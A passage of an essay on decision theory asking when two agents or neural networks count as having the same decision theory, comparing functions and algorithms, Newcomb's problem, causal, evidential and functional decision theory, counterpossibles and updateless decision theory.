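# Same choices, different computations: when do two agents have the same decision theory?

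## Functions, algorithms and decision theories

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, given what an agent believes and wants. People usually compare two such rules by checking which act each one recommends in the same problem. But two agents, or two neural networks, can make the same choice in every problem anyone gives them and still reach it by different internal steps. It is not obvious whether they have the same decision theory or different theories that happen to recommend the same acts.

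For many purposes this question doesn't matter, but it does for functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function in every system that computes that function, so it needs a view on which systems those are. If making the same choices is enough for a stranger to count as one of them, the agent should treat the stranger's choice as changing with its own, but if the stranger must also reason the same way, the agent often should not.

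### One function, many algorithms

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with one output. *Behavior versus structure*, a short wiki page on the theory of agents, describes a function as a set of ordered pairs, so two functions are equal when they contain the same pairs. The set does not record how to get from an input to its output. An algorithm is a step-by-step way of computing a function.

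The sorting function, for example, pairs every list of numbers with the same numbers in ascending order. Mergesort computes it by cutting the list in half, sorting each half the same way, and merging the results, always taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, then sorts each of those groups the same way. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, both return 1, 2, 3, 4, but they make different comparisons. Mergesort sorts the halves into 1, 3 and 2, 4, then merges them, making five comparisons in all. Quicksort, if it always picks the first item of a group, makes four, comparing 3 with each of the others and then 1 with 2. It never compares 4 with 2, which mergesort does when it sorts the second half.

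Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, uses mergesort and quicksort to distinguish programs, algorithms and functions. Students told to program mergesort independently will write many different programs for one algorithm, and mergesort and quicksort are two algorithms for one function. How finely to divide programs into algorithms is partly up to the theorist. At one extreme, every program is a separate algorithm. At the other, all programs that compute the same function count as one algorithm, so the distinction between algorithms and functions disappears. Yanofsky draws the line between these extremes, for example by treating two programs as one algorithm if they differ only in the order in which they do two unrelated tasks, and concedes that where to draw it is "really a subjective decision". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*,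 go further and argue that no precise relation between programs captures the ordinary idea of sameness between algorithms.

Two programs compute the same function if they give the same result on every input. This definition is precise, but can be hard to check. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of*, whether two programs meet it is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can answer correctly for every pair of programs. If the list of inputs is finite and both programs halt on all of them, one can run both on each input and compare the results.

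### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists encountered the same distinction when they tried to explain the mind by writing programs that imitate it. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, calls a theory "weakly equivalent" to a person if it accounts only for the input-output behaviour observed in the laboratory, and "strongly equivalent" if it is also meant to give the algorithm that produces the behaviour. In his example, computers get the same answers to arithmetic problems as schoolchildren but use binary operations that schools don't teach, so a program that adds correctly may explain very little about how people add.

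Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* gives a stricter definition that applies directly to pairs of programs. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and whenever the first procedure goes from state A to state B, the second goes from A's counterpart to B's.

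Buller applies this to an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. One program computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Another replaces the final n with (2n − n). Their outputs match for every n, but the second program also doubles n and subtracts n from the result. Flanagan thought a scientist studying the computer could accept either formula as a genuine explanation of what it does. Buller answers that, as accounts of how the computer works, the formulas are rival hypotheses about its intermediate states and cannot both be true.

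For inputs 1 to 5, the long product in the same formula is zero, so the program returns its input unchanged, as a program that only copies its input would. For input 6, it returns 126, while the copying program returns 6. The two programs are therefore not even weakly equivalent, but you couldn't tell them apart by testing only inputs 1 to 5.

One might suspect that strong equivalence lies beyond the reach of evidence unless somebody opens the machine. Pylyshyn disagrees, and describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a few letters, saw a single letter, and pressed one button if it belonged to the set and another if it did not. A search through memory that stops at a match gives the same answers as a search that always runs to the end. The timing should differ, though. If the search stops at a match, each extra letter in the set should slow the "no" answers about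 twice as much as the "yes" answers, since a successful search ends on average about halfway through. Sternberg found equal slowing, which suggests that people search the whole set. (Response times are behaviour too, so "same behaviour" already depends on what the observer has decided to count as output. Here the output is the choice alone.)

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The standard case for telling decision theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if she predicted two-boxing,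 so the agent's choice cannot change the contents.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The choice does not affect what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the million is there. A CDT agent therefore two-boxes.

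Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on performing that act. One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. The expected utility of two-boxing is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes.

FDT recommends whichever output of an agent's decision function would have the best results if everything that computes the function produced that output. The predictor used an accurate model of the agent, so she compares what would happen if she and the model both produced one output with what would happen if they both produced the other. Yudkowsky and Soares formalise this as setting a variable that represents the function's output. The expected-utility calculation is the same as EDT's, so an FDT agent one-boxes.

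Philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing is rational, but nothing below depends on the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality.

EDT and FDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT recommends that an agent who enjoys smoking abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, because smoking does not cause the cancer and the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning. So an agent that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem may be following either EDT or FDT, and that choice does not show which.

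It is also ambiguous what "following" a theory means. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can read EDT's formula as a constraint on the probabilities an agent uses, as advice about how to imagine the results of each act, or as a step-by-step procedure that a person could carry out or a programmer could build into a machine. They allow the same three readings for CDT's formula. An agent might choose in accordance with the formula without ever carrying out the procedure, and the four networks below differ in this way.

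### Four networks that play Newcomb's problem

Let the predictor's accuracy be p, let the opaque box hold M or nothing, and let the sure sum in the transparent box be K. Suppose an agent treats the prediction as varying with its choice, as both EDT and FDT agents do here. One-boxing is then worth pM. Two-boxing is worth (1 − p)M + K, because the opaque box is full only if the predictor made a mistake. The agent one-boxes when

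pM > (1 − p)M + K, which is the same as p > (1 + K/M)/2.

For the standard sums the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, arrived at the same figure without assuming that the predictor is equally good with both kinds of chooser; only the average of the two accuracies matters. (Lewis himself would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was.)

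Four hypothetical neural networks each take p, M and K as inputs and output "one box" or "both boxes", with "both boxes" for a tie.

The summing network computes pM and (1 − p)M + K and compares them. The ratio network checks whether 2p − 1 exceeds K/M, without computing the value of either option. Its test is the same inequality rearranged, so with exact arithmetic the two networks make the same choice for any positive M. With p = 0.8, M = 1,000,000 and K = 600,000, the options tie at 800,000, but in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic 2p − 1 is slightly above 0.6, so the ratio network would take one box.

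The table network is a lookup table that stores an answer for each input and calculates nothing. Suppose its table fixes M at 1,000,000 and covers every p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and every K from 1,000 to 1,000,000 in steps of 1,000. The table then has 101,000 entries, all correct according to the inequality above.

The threshold network compares p with a stored 0.5005 and ignores M and K altogether.

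With M = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000, the four networks make the same choice at every p in the table. If K is instead 600,000 and p is 0.7, one-boxing is worth 700,000 and two-boxing is worth 300,000 + 600,000 = 900,000. The summing, ratio and table networks take both boxes. The threshold network takes one, because it only compares p with 0.5005, and 0.7 is higher.

| K (with M = 1,000,000) | p | Summing, ratio and table networks; EDT and FDT | Threshold network | CDT |
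|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | one box | one box | both boxes |
| 600,000 | 0.70 | both boxes | one box | both boxes |
| 600,000 | 0.90 | one box | one box | both boxes |

In the third row, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes, so the threshold network's choice there fits none of them. At the standard sums it takes one box, as EDT and FDT recommend, so someone who had seen only those choices would have had good reason to think it followed one of those two theories.

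That raises the question of which inputs two systems must make the same choices on to count as having the same decision theory. A tester who tried every hundredth of p, and every K in the table up to 19,000, would find no difference between the threshold network and the others, but over the whole table the threshold network gives the wrong answer in 24,550 of the 101,000 cases. The table network matches the summing network on the whole table but has no entry for p = 0.705. Even perfect agreement over all values of p, M and K would not show whether a network belongs with EDT or with FDT, because none of these networks can take the smoking lesion problem as an input. *Behavior versus structure* draws the practical lesson for AI systems that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to the rest, where the internal structure determines what happens.

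No set of inputs can settle whether two agents must share more than their choices to have the same decision theory. The summing and ratio networks agree for every positive M, so no Newcomb problem can distinguish them. If agreement is enough, they have the same decision theory, and so does the table network as long as the inputs stay on its grid. If process matters too, we need to say which differences in process count. Rearranging an inequality seems unlikely to give a network a new decision theory. It is more plausible that a table of 101,000 stored answers, which never compares the options, does not use any of the three theories.

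## What functional decision theory means by the same decision function

An FDT agent has to work out which other systems share its decision function, and the answer depends on what a decision function is. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term in more than one way. Their equation describes it most exactly, but whoever applies the equation still has to do the hardest part.

### The variable that an FDT agent sets

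In their account, an agent has a model of the world. For each available act, it alters the model to represent how things would be if it took that act. It then chooses the act whose altered model has the highest expected utility. CDT, EDT and FDT differ only in what the model contains and how the agent alters it.

A CDT agent's model consists of a probability distribution P and a graph G, whose arrows run from causes to effects. To imagine an act a, the agent sets the variable ACT to a, follows the arrows out of it, recalculates every variable they lead to, and leaves the rest alone. Yudkowsky and Soares take this operation, written "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If x is what the agent has observed (the value of a variable OBS), V is the value of the outcome and E is an expected value, then

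CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).

In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from ACT to the prediction, so a CDT agent two-boxes.

An FDT agent's model also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. Another, F for short, stands for whatever FDT returns when its inputs are the agent's own P, G and x. The agent sets F instead of ACT:

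FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(F = a)).

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from F to both the act and the prediction. Setting F therefore changes both, so the agent one-boxes. In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow leads from F to the act but not to the cancer, so the agent smokes.

The agent's model contains a variable for the output of the procedure that is using the model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this isn't circular, because the agent needs only a name for that output and doesn't have to know its value in advance. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

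F concerns a single input, as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows. The predictor, still right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the money there. The graph now has one variable for what FDT returns on seeing the million and another for what it returns on seeing an empty box. Suppose the agent sees the million, and let q be its probability that it would take both boxes if the second were empty. Setting the "million" variable to one-boxing is worth $(990,000 + 10q), and setting it to two-boxing is worth $(10,010 + 990q), so the agent takes one box. It uses the same q in both sums, so it imagines its function giving a different answer for a full box without changing the answer for an empty one.

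In two footnotes, though, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, meaning an act for every possible observation. They set this version aside because, as far as they can tell, it matters only in problems with several agents, which are the relevant problems for deciding what two agents share.

### Adding calculators and pink calculators

The arrows out of F are supposed to represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They introduce it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators "may differ in design", but if both work, anyone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other also shows 7336, even though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

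Two calculators can show the same answer without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, so Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine one on the far side of the universe, whose makers discovered arithmetic independently. It would show 7336 too.

Correlation alone does not amount to subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by chance. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other. But if a scribe writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows, what the scribe writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence in functional decision theory.

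A jammed calculator that shows 7336 whatever keys one presses falls somewhere between these examples. It gets this sum right only by luck, much as the pink calculators match by luck. Giving the same output on one input therefore can't be enough for subjunctive dependence, which requires the calculator to show 7336 because that is what the sum comes to.

How the answer got there seems to matter much less. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) discusses an agent that meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicts perfectly and has already settled on a city. He may know nothing about how the agent thinks and just look up the city in an appointment book. Levinstein and Soares hold that the book's entry still depends on the output of the agent's decision algorithm, so the agent should expect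 Death wherever it goes, and should stay and save the dollar. The book is a lookup table that computes nothing, like the table network in the previous section.

Levinstein and Soares contrast this with a predictor who looks only at the agent's eye colour. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent will not see the prediction as depending on its algorithm, so it will take both boxes. The book and the eye-colour rule both have excellent records, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The difference is that the book's entry would have changed if the agent had been going to choose differently, whereas its eyes would still have been blue. Levinstein and Soares concede that they need a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm.

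### What twins have in common

The twin prisoner's dilemma raises the question more directly, because the other party also makes a choice. Two psychological twins sit in separate rooms, and each decides whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. An FDT agent cooperates, because it expects the twin's choice to change with its own. The founding papers support three readings of what the twins must share for that expectation to make sense.

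They might share only the output on this one input. That is all the equation requires, since F covers a single combination of beliefs, graph and observations. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes use "decision function" this narrowly. In their treatment of the smoking lesion, the agent doesn't know whether it likes smoking, and they say it could be running either of two decision functions, FDT applied to the model of an agent that likes smoking or FDT applied to the model of one that doesn't. In this sense, two agents that both follow FDT but want different things would not have the same decision function.

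Alternatively, the twins might share a whole function, so that they agree on every input. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "a fixed mathematical function", and Levinstein and Soares's abstract refers to "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function". Calculators of different design fit this reading well, because they can compute the same function by different methods.

There is also good evidence that the twins are meant to share an algorithm. In the 2017 paper, they "reason the same way, using the same considerations", and a decision function is a collection of "rules and methods" for getting from beliefs and goals to an action. That describes a procedure better than a set of pairs. Levinstein and Soares say more explicitly that an agent has control over the algorithm its twin implements "because those are the same algorithm", and their slogan for FDT is "Intervene on your algorithm,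 not on your action". In an earlier workshop version, Soares and Levinstein (2017) had claimed only that an agent controls the algorithm's output. According to a note in the later version, FDT prescribes which act to perform, not which algorithm to have.

Whether two of the networks that play Newcomb's problem have the same decision function depends on which of these readings we use. The summing and threshold networks give the same output at the standard sums of money, but they compute different functions. The summing and ratio networks compute the same function, at least in exact arithmetic, by different steps. If twins must share an algorithm, these two are twins only when we describe the algorithm loosely enough to leave out how each network makes the comparison.

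FDT does not plainly identify agents by their algorithms. Levinstein and Soares tell the reader to think of himself as instantiating an algorithm, but they justify this by pointing out that instances of the same *function* never differ on the same input. They can switch between the two words because their twins are alike in all three respects. The more recent *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) uses "function" throughout its summary of FDT. It adds that other users of an agent's decision function matter to the agent only if their decisions affect it.

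Requiring exact sameness would be too strict. Levinstein and Soares describe a twin that runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor has an accurate representation of the agent's decision function but does not literally implement it. If an imperfect copy is good enough, FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms or functions, and Levinstein and Soares say that no full theory of such similarity exists.

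### Supposing that a function had a different output

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes the main difficulty. Let f be an agent's decision function and x its problem, and suppose that f(x) = b. To evaluate some other act c, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c. But that is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. A conditional that supposes something logically impossible is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT needs counterpossibles, and regard the lack of a satisfactory theory of them as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

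Defining a function as a set of input-output pairs makes matters worse, because replacing the pair (x, b) with (x, c) then produces a different function. It makes no sense to ask what the same function would be like with another output. The question seems to need something finer-grained than a set of pairs, which stays the same while we vary its output. A procedure looks like a better candidate. One can read a page of source code without knowing what it returns and consider each possible answer in turn, which is impossible with a complete list of pairs because the list already includes the answer.

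This is some reason to think that FDT needs algorithms, but not a conclusive one, because what an algorithm returns on a given input is also a matter of mathematics. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, mergesort can only return 1, 2, 3, 4. To imagine it returning anything else, we have to imagine, say, that 3 is not greater than 1, or that the right steps produce a different result. Thinking of a procedure gives the agent something to hold fixed when it supposes a different output, but that supposition is still impossible.

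The equation uses "FDT(P, G, x)" as a label for a node in a graph, and holds fixed neither a set of input-output pairs nor a procedure. Whoever draws the graph decides whether another program's behaviour also depends on that node, and the equation works equally well either way.

Levinstein and Soares themselves treat the function as fixed in a problem called Murder Lesion, where a brain lesion makes people more willing to shoot a despot and also makes them miss. They rule out an arrow from the lesion to the FDT variable, because FDT's inputs fully determine its output and no lesion can change it. In their graph, the lesion affects which algorithm the agent runs, and that algorithm only sometimes follows FDT's recommendation. So what a function returns is necessary, but which function controls an agent's behaviour is a contingent fact about its brain.

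Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem of counterpossibles technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison fits an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do. But their FDT agent can be almost certain that it will one-box and still has to evaluate two-boxing. They admit that they have no definition of probabilities conditional on a logical falsehood, which is partly why they use Pearl's operation on a graph they take as given.

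They also argue that CDT is in no better position, because a deterministic CDT agent imagines acts that it cannot perform. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He denies that CDT needs impossible suppositions. He says that when we consider what would happen if someone took one box, we consider a situation in which that person's decision function outputs one-boxing. Schwarz seems to be right that there is a difference here, because an agent's past may rule out an act without making it mathematically impossible.

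He has three more specific worries about supposing the impossible. First, in ordinary proofs by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. Second, the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes, and then its probabilities no longer obey the usual rules. Third, it is unclear whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one. If its other answers changed too, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of the good that a different act would do in another.

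The graph for the transparent boxes avoids that last worry by using a separate variable for each observation. But Yudkowsky and Soares give no general argument for drawing the graph this way. The choice is also harder to defend if twins share a whole function or an algorithm, since changing a procedure would normally affect its answers to many problems.

### Supposing a different agent instead

An agent could try to avoid asking what would happen if its decision function behaved differently by asking instead what would happen if it used another function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject this variant, which they call FDT′. An FDT′ agent whose actual function is d works out how well it would do with each of a set of other functions in place of d, and copies the best. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has predicted the output of d. If the agent imagines having a one-boxing function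 while the prediction about d stays the same, the prediction no longer depends on what the agent does. To preserve that dependence, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like the new function. That requires a view about how things would be if d behaved differently, which the variant was supposed to avoid.

This argument assumes that the predictor would still be predicting d if the agent used another function. It is more natural to think that she predicts the *agent*. If the agent had been built differently, she would have based her prediction on a different function, and that scenario is possible.

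Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this is an ordinary supposition that might be true. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two senses of "my decision algorithm". The phrase can refer to the function the agent actually uses, which could not have a different output. It can also refer to whatever function the agent uses in the imagined situation, just as "the mayor" can mean whoever would hold the office. In this second sense, the algorithm's output could be different, and Kocurek argues that with this reading FDT still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the lesion problem, and staying in Damascus.

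Most people don't know which function describes their decisions, so Kocurek thinks they rarely need the impossible supposition. An agent does need that supposition if it is certain which function it uses and would stay certain whatever the function returned. A program that can read its own source code might be in this position, and FDT was designed with artificial agents in mind from the start.

Newcomb's predictor and Death both base what they do on the agent, so supposing that the agent is different changes what they do. Twins are harder, because supposing that one twin is the kind that cooperates does not by itself imply anything about the other. If the twins were built from one template, the agent could suppose that the template was different. But an agent shares no template with a stranger who arrived at the same function independently, like the calculator on the far side of the universe.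 The agent must then either treat the stranger's choice as fixed, and lose part of what subjunctive dependence was meant to provide, or suppose something about the function they share, which again requires a counterpossible.

The two proposals also sort agents differently. Schwarz's "kind of agent who chooses A" includes anyone who makes that choice in this problem, however they reach it. Kocurek represents a decision algorithm as a function that assigns an expected value to each option, so two agents could always make the same choices and still have different algorithms. The summing network calculates expected values, but the ratio network doesn't. Kocurek adds in a note that some purposes may need an even finer notion, which allows several algorithms for the same input-output pairs.

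### Finding the dependences

FDT takes its graph as given. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for the non-causal arrows FDT needs, and they call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of the theory. They aren't sure that Pearl's framework can be extended to these arrows. An obvious obstacle is that an experimenter can't change the value of 6288 + 1048 and watch what happens, as they could with the setting of a valve.

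In one of several later attempts, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider twins whose identical source code compiles into the same policy. To imagine a different policy, an agent could suppose that only its own copy of the code had compiled differently, which would leave the twin's policy unchanged, or that the code had compiled differently everywhere, which would change the twin's policy too. They define FDT using the second supposition, and have the agent choose a whole decision rule instead of a single act. This is a clear example of a procedure that stays the same while its output varies. But the set-up assumes identical code, so the definition would not settle whether to connect the two policies if somebody else had written the twin in another programming language.

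*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* offers a definition that looks easier to test: a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it rests on correlations that would survive a change in the agent's source code. If we gave the blue-eyed agent new code that made it one-box, a predictor who went by eye colour would be wrong, so her prediction did not subjunctively depend on the agent. A predictor who ran the agent's code would still be right. The test has the same limitation as Schwarz's proposal, since changing one twin's code doesn't change the other's.

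Others have worked directly on the impossible suppositions, or counterpossibles. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, sketched an informal scheme in the hope of formalising it later. Kocurek lists several existing accounts, some of which add impossible worlds to the usual theory of "what if" statements, and others of which add necessary facts to causal graphs. He favours treating a counterpossible as a change in what the agent's words mean. The theorist can then describe the agent's probabilities in ordinary logic, which would answer Schwarz's worry about incoherence. This approach doesn't tell the agent which changes of meaning are reasonable, which Kocurek says depends on context. He suspects that no single graph will suit every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs serve them best. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* drops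 counterpossibles and has the agent look for an isomorphism, a relabelling of inputs and outputs that makes its own function the same as another system's.

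## The view that the same choices make the same decision theory

On the simplest view, two agents have the same decision theory if they would make the same choice in every possible decision problem, even if they use different algorithms to reach it. This view fits how many philosophers understand CDT and EDT, and much of what the inventors of FDT and related theories have written.

### Acting rightly without calculating

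In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for judging acts, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing them. In chess, whoever checkmates first wins, but a player who thought only about that standard would play badly. Players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that maximises total wellbeing, and someone could meet that standard in every decision without having heard of utilitarianism.

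MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness. Each ranks an agent's options, given its beliefs and preferences, but leaves open how the agent should find the best one. If two agents always choose the same act in the same circumstances, they satisfy the same criteria, so no such criterion could make only one of them a CDT agent. If having a decision theory instead meant carrying out its calculation every time, the odd consequence would be that hardly anyone has one. MacAskill says that he runs none of the three theories himself and that his brain couldn't handle the calculations.

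Yudkowsky and Soares also find it useful to distinguish which theory an agent follows from *how* she follows its prescriptions. This distinction makes sense only if agents can follow the same theory in different ways.

FDT is less clearly a criterion for acts than CDT and EDT are. MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn an agent the most over its lifetime, so FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". If he is right, the argument from criteria works better for CDT and EDT than for FDT. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) argues that decision theories concern which decisions are wise, not how to program an AI. One reader replied that this wins the argument by definition. The same reply applies to the argument from criteria, because stipulating that a decision theory is a criterion for acts already makes the agent's reasoning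 irrelevant.

### Which choices have to match

"The same choices" needs some refinement, because agents with the same decision theory can choose differently. Two CDT agents will order different drinks if one prefers tea and the other coffee. Agents can also make the same choice using different theories. For example, a CDT agent will one-box in Newcomb's problem, just like an EDT agent with ordinary beliefs, if it believes that one-boxing causes the predictor's earlier decision to fill the opaque box.

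The remedy is to count beliefs and preferences among the inputs, as FDT's equation already does with P and G. A decision theory is then a function from beliefs, preferences, options and observations to acts, and two agents share it if they would choose alike whenever all four were the same. This makes sameness harder to test, because an experimenter can easily give a network a new value of p but usually can't give an agent new beliefs about causation. The experimenter also can't infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, because a one-boxer may combine EDT with ordinary beliefs or CDT with strange ones. So the view defines sameness in terms of choices, but observing those choices may not be enough to establish it.

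This view needs an exception for ties, because none of the three equations determines which of two equally good acts to choose. Two agents could both follow EDT perfectly and still choose differently at a tie. It seems reasonable to require agreement only where one act is best. An experimenter can check whether a disagreement comes from a tie by adding a dollar to one option and then to the other. If the agents are indifferent, both will choose whichever option has the extra dollar.

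Even with this exception, the view divides theories more finely than their names do. Yudkowsky and Soares mention versions of EDT that smoke in the smoking lesion problem and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On this view, these are different theories from standard EDT. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, published a conversation titled *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* in 2021. In it, he guesses that people around MIRI also divide theories finely, and would sort ten distinct decision algorithms into about eight decision theories, while a philosopher would sort them into about two.

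The two agents must also agree on much more than everyday problems. CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same act whenever the only things correlated with an act are its effects, so a lifetime of ordinary shopping might never distinguish them. Agreement on Newcomb's problem alone isn't enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If the acts are labeled "both boxes" and "one box", it always recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The difference would show only if the labels or the problem changed.

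Some of the inputs that matter may never occur. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She predicts perfectly, and she starts the program and sends a letter demanding payment only if she expects the agent to pay. CDT and EDT agents would pay, so they get the letter. An FDT agent would refuse, so it never gets one and never has to refuse. A CDT agent who has never met a blackmailer hasn't answered such a letter either, but it doesn't have the same decision theory as the FDT agent, because it would pay if it got one.

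By this standard, the summing and ratio networks from the first section match each other, apart from rounding differences, and the threshold and table networks match neither of them. Strictly speaking, none of the four has a complete decision theory, because they can take only Newcomb problems as inputs. The summing and ratio networks share at most a part of one, and that part belongs to both EDT and FDT.

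Real machines also make mistakes. Rounding can lead a network to take the slightly worse of two nearly equal options, and it would be absurd to say that this gives it a new decision theory. A defender of the view can reply that the network computes the right function and occasionally makes a mistake, much as Yudkowsky and Soares speak of "well-functioning" calculators, but we can't tell from a list of the network's actual outputs which ones are mistakes.

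### Problems that pay only for behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality by arguing that the problem is fair. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. A predictor who scanned a man's brain and fined him for following CDT would be treating him unfairly. But Newcomb's predictor cares only about whether he takes one box, not how or why he does so.

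Two agents that make the same choices will do equally well in any fair problem. At the standard sums of money, the summing network and the table network both take one box, so their expected payoffs are equal. If the point of comparing decision theories is to find out which earns the most, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, there is no reason to distinguish agents that always make the same choices.

The argument assumes that the predictor predicts both agents equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she doesn't care how an agent one-boxes so long as it does so "predictably", but how predictable an agent is may well depend on how it works. If she were right about the table network 99% of the time and the summing network only 90% of the time, one-boxing would be worth $990,000 to the first and $900,000 to the second. These seem to be two different problems, because the predictor's accuracy, p,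 is part of the description of each. If so, an agent's inner workings can affect which problem it faces.

A critic might also object that the world is often unfair, so two agents with the same choices but different reasoning could fare very differently. MacAskill points out that if people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would want his child to follow some other theory. But a trait can affect how an agent fares without being part of its decision theory. If a casino paid a bonus to people with red hair, nobody would conclude that hair colour was part of their decision theory. The defender can say the same about reasoning that makes no difference to any choice.

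### Choosing a whole mapping

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT, supports the view more directly. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. S considers what would follow from returning Y instead of an alternative. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y. Wei Dai holds that the choice of output for S must also affect a program that calls a different subroutine, S′, if S′ always gives the same output as S on the same input. S′ may have none of S's steps, so the connection depends only on the two giving the same outputs for the same inputs.

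Here Wei Dai explains what a choice affects, not when two agents have the same decision theory. S also has to recognise that S′ is equivalent to it. Wei Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this, and leaves open how to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

In 2010 Wei Dai revised the theory because of a problem with two copies of one agent, numbered 1 and 2. Each learns its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. Suppose copy 1 considers only its own output. If it thinks that copy 2's choice will match its own, whichever it picks, both options look worthless. If it thinks that copy 2 will do the opposite, both options look equally good, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A.

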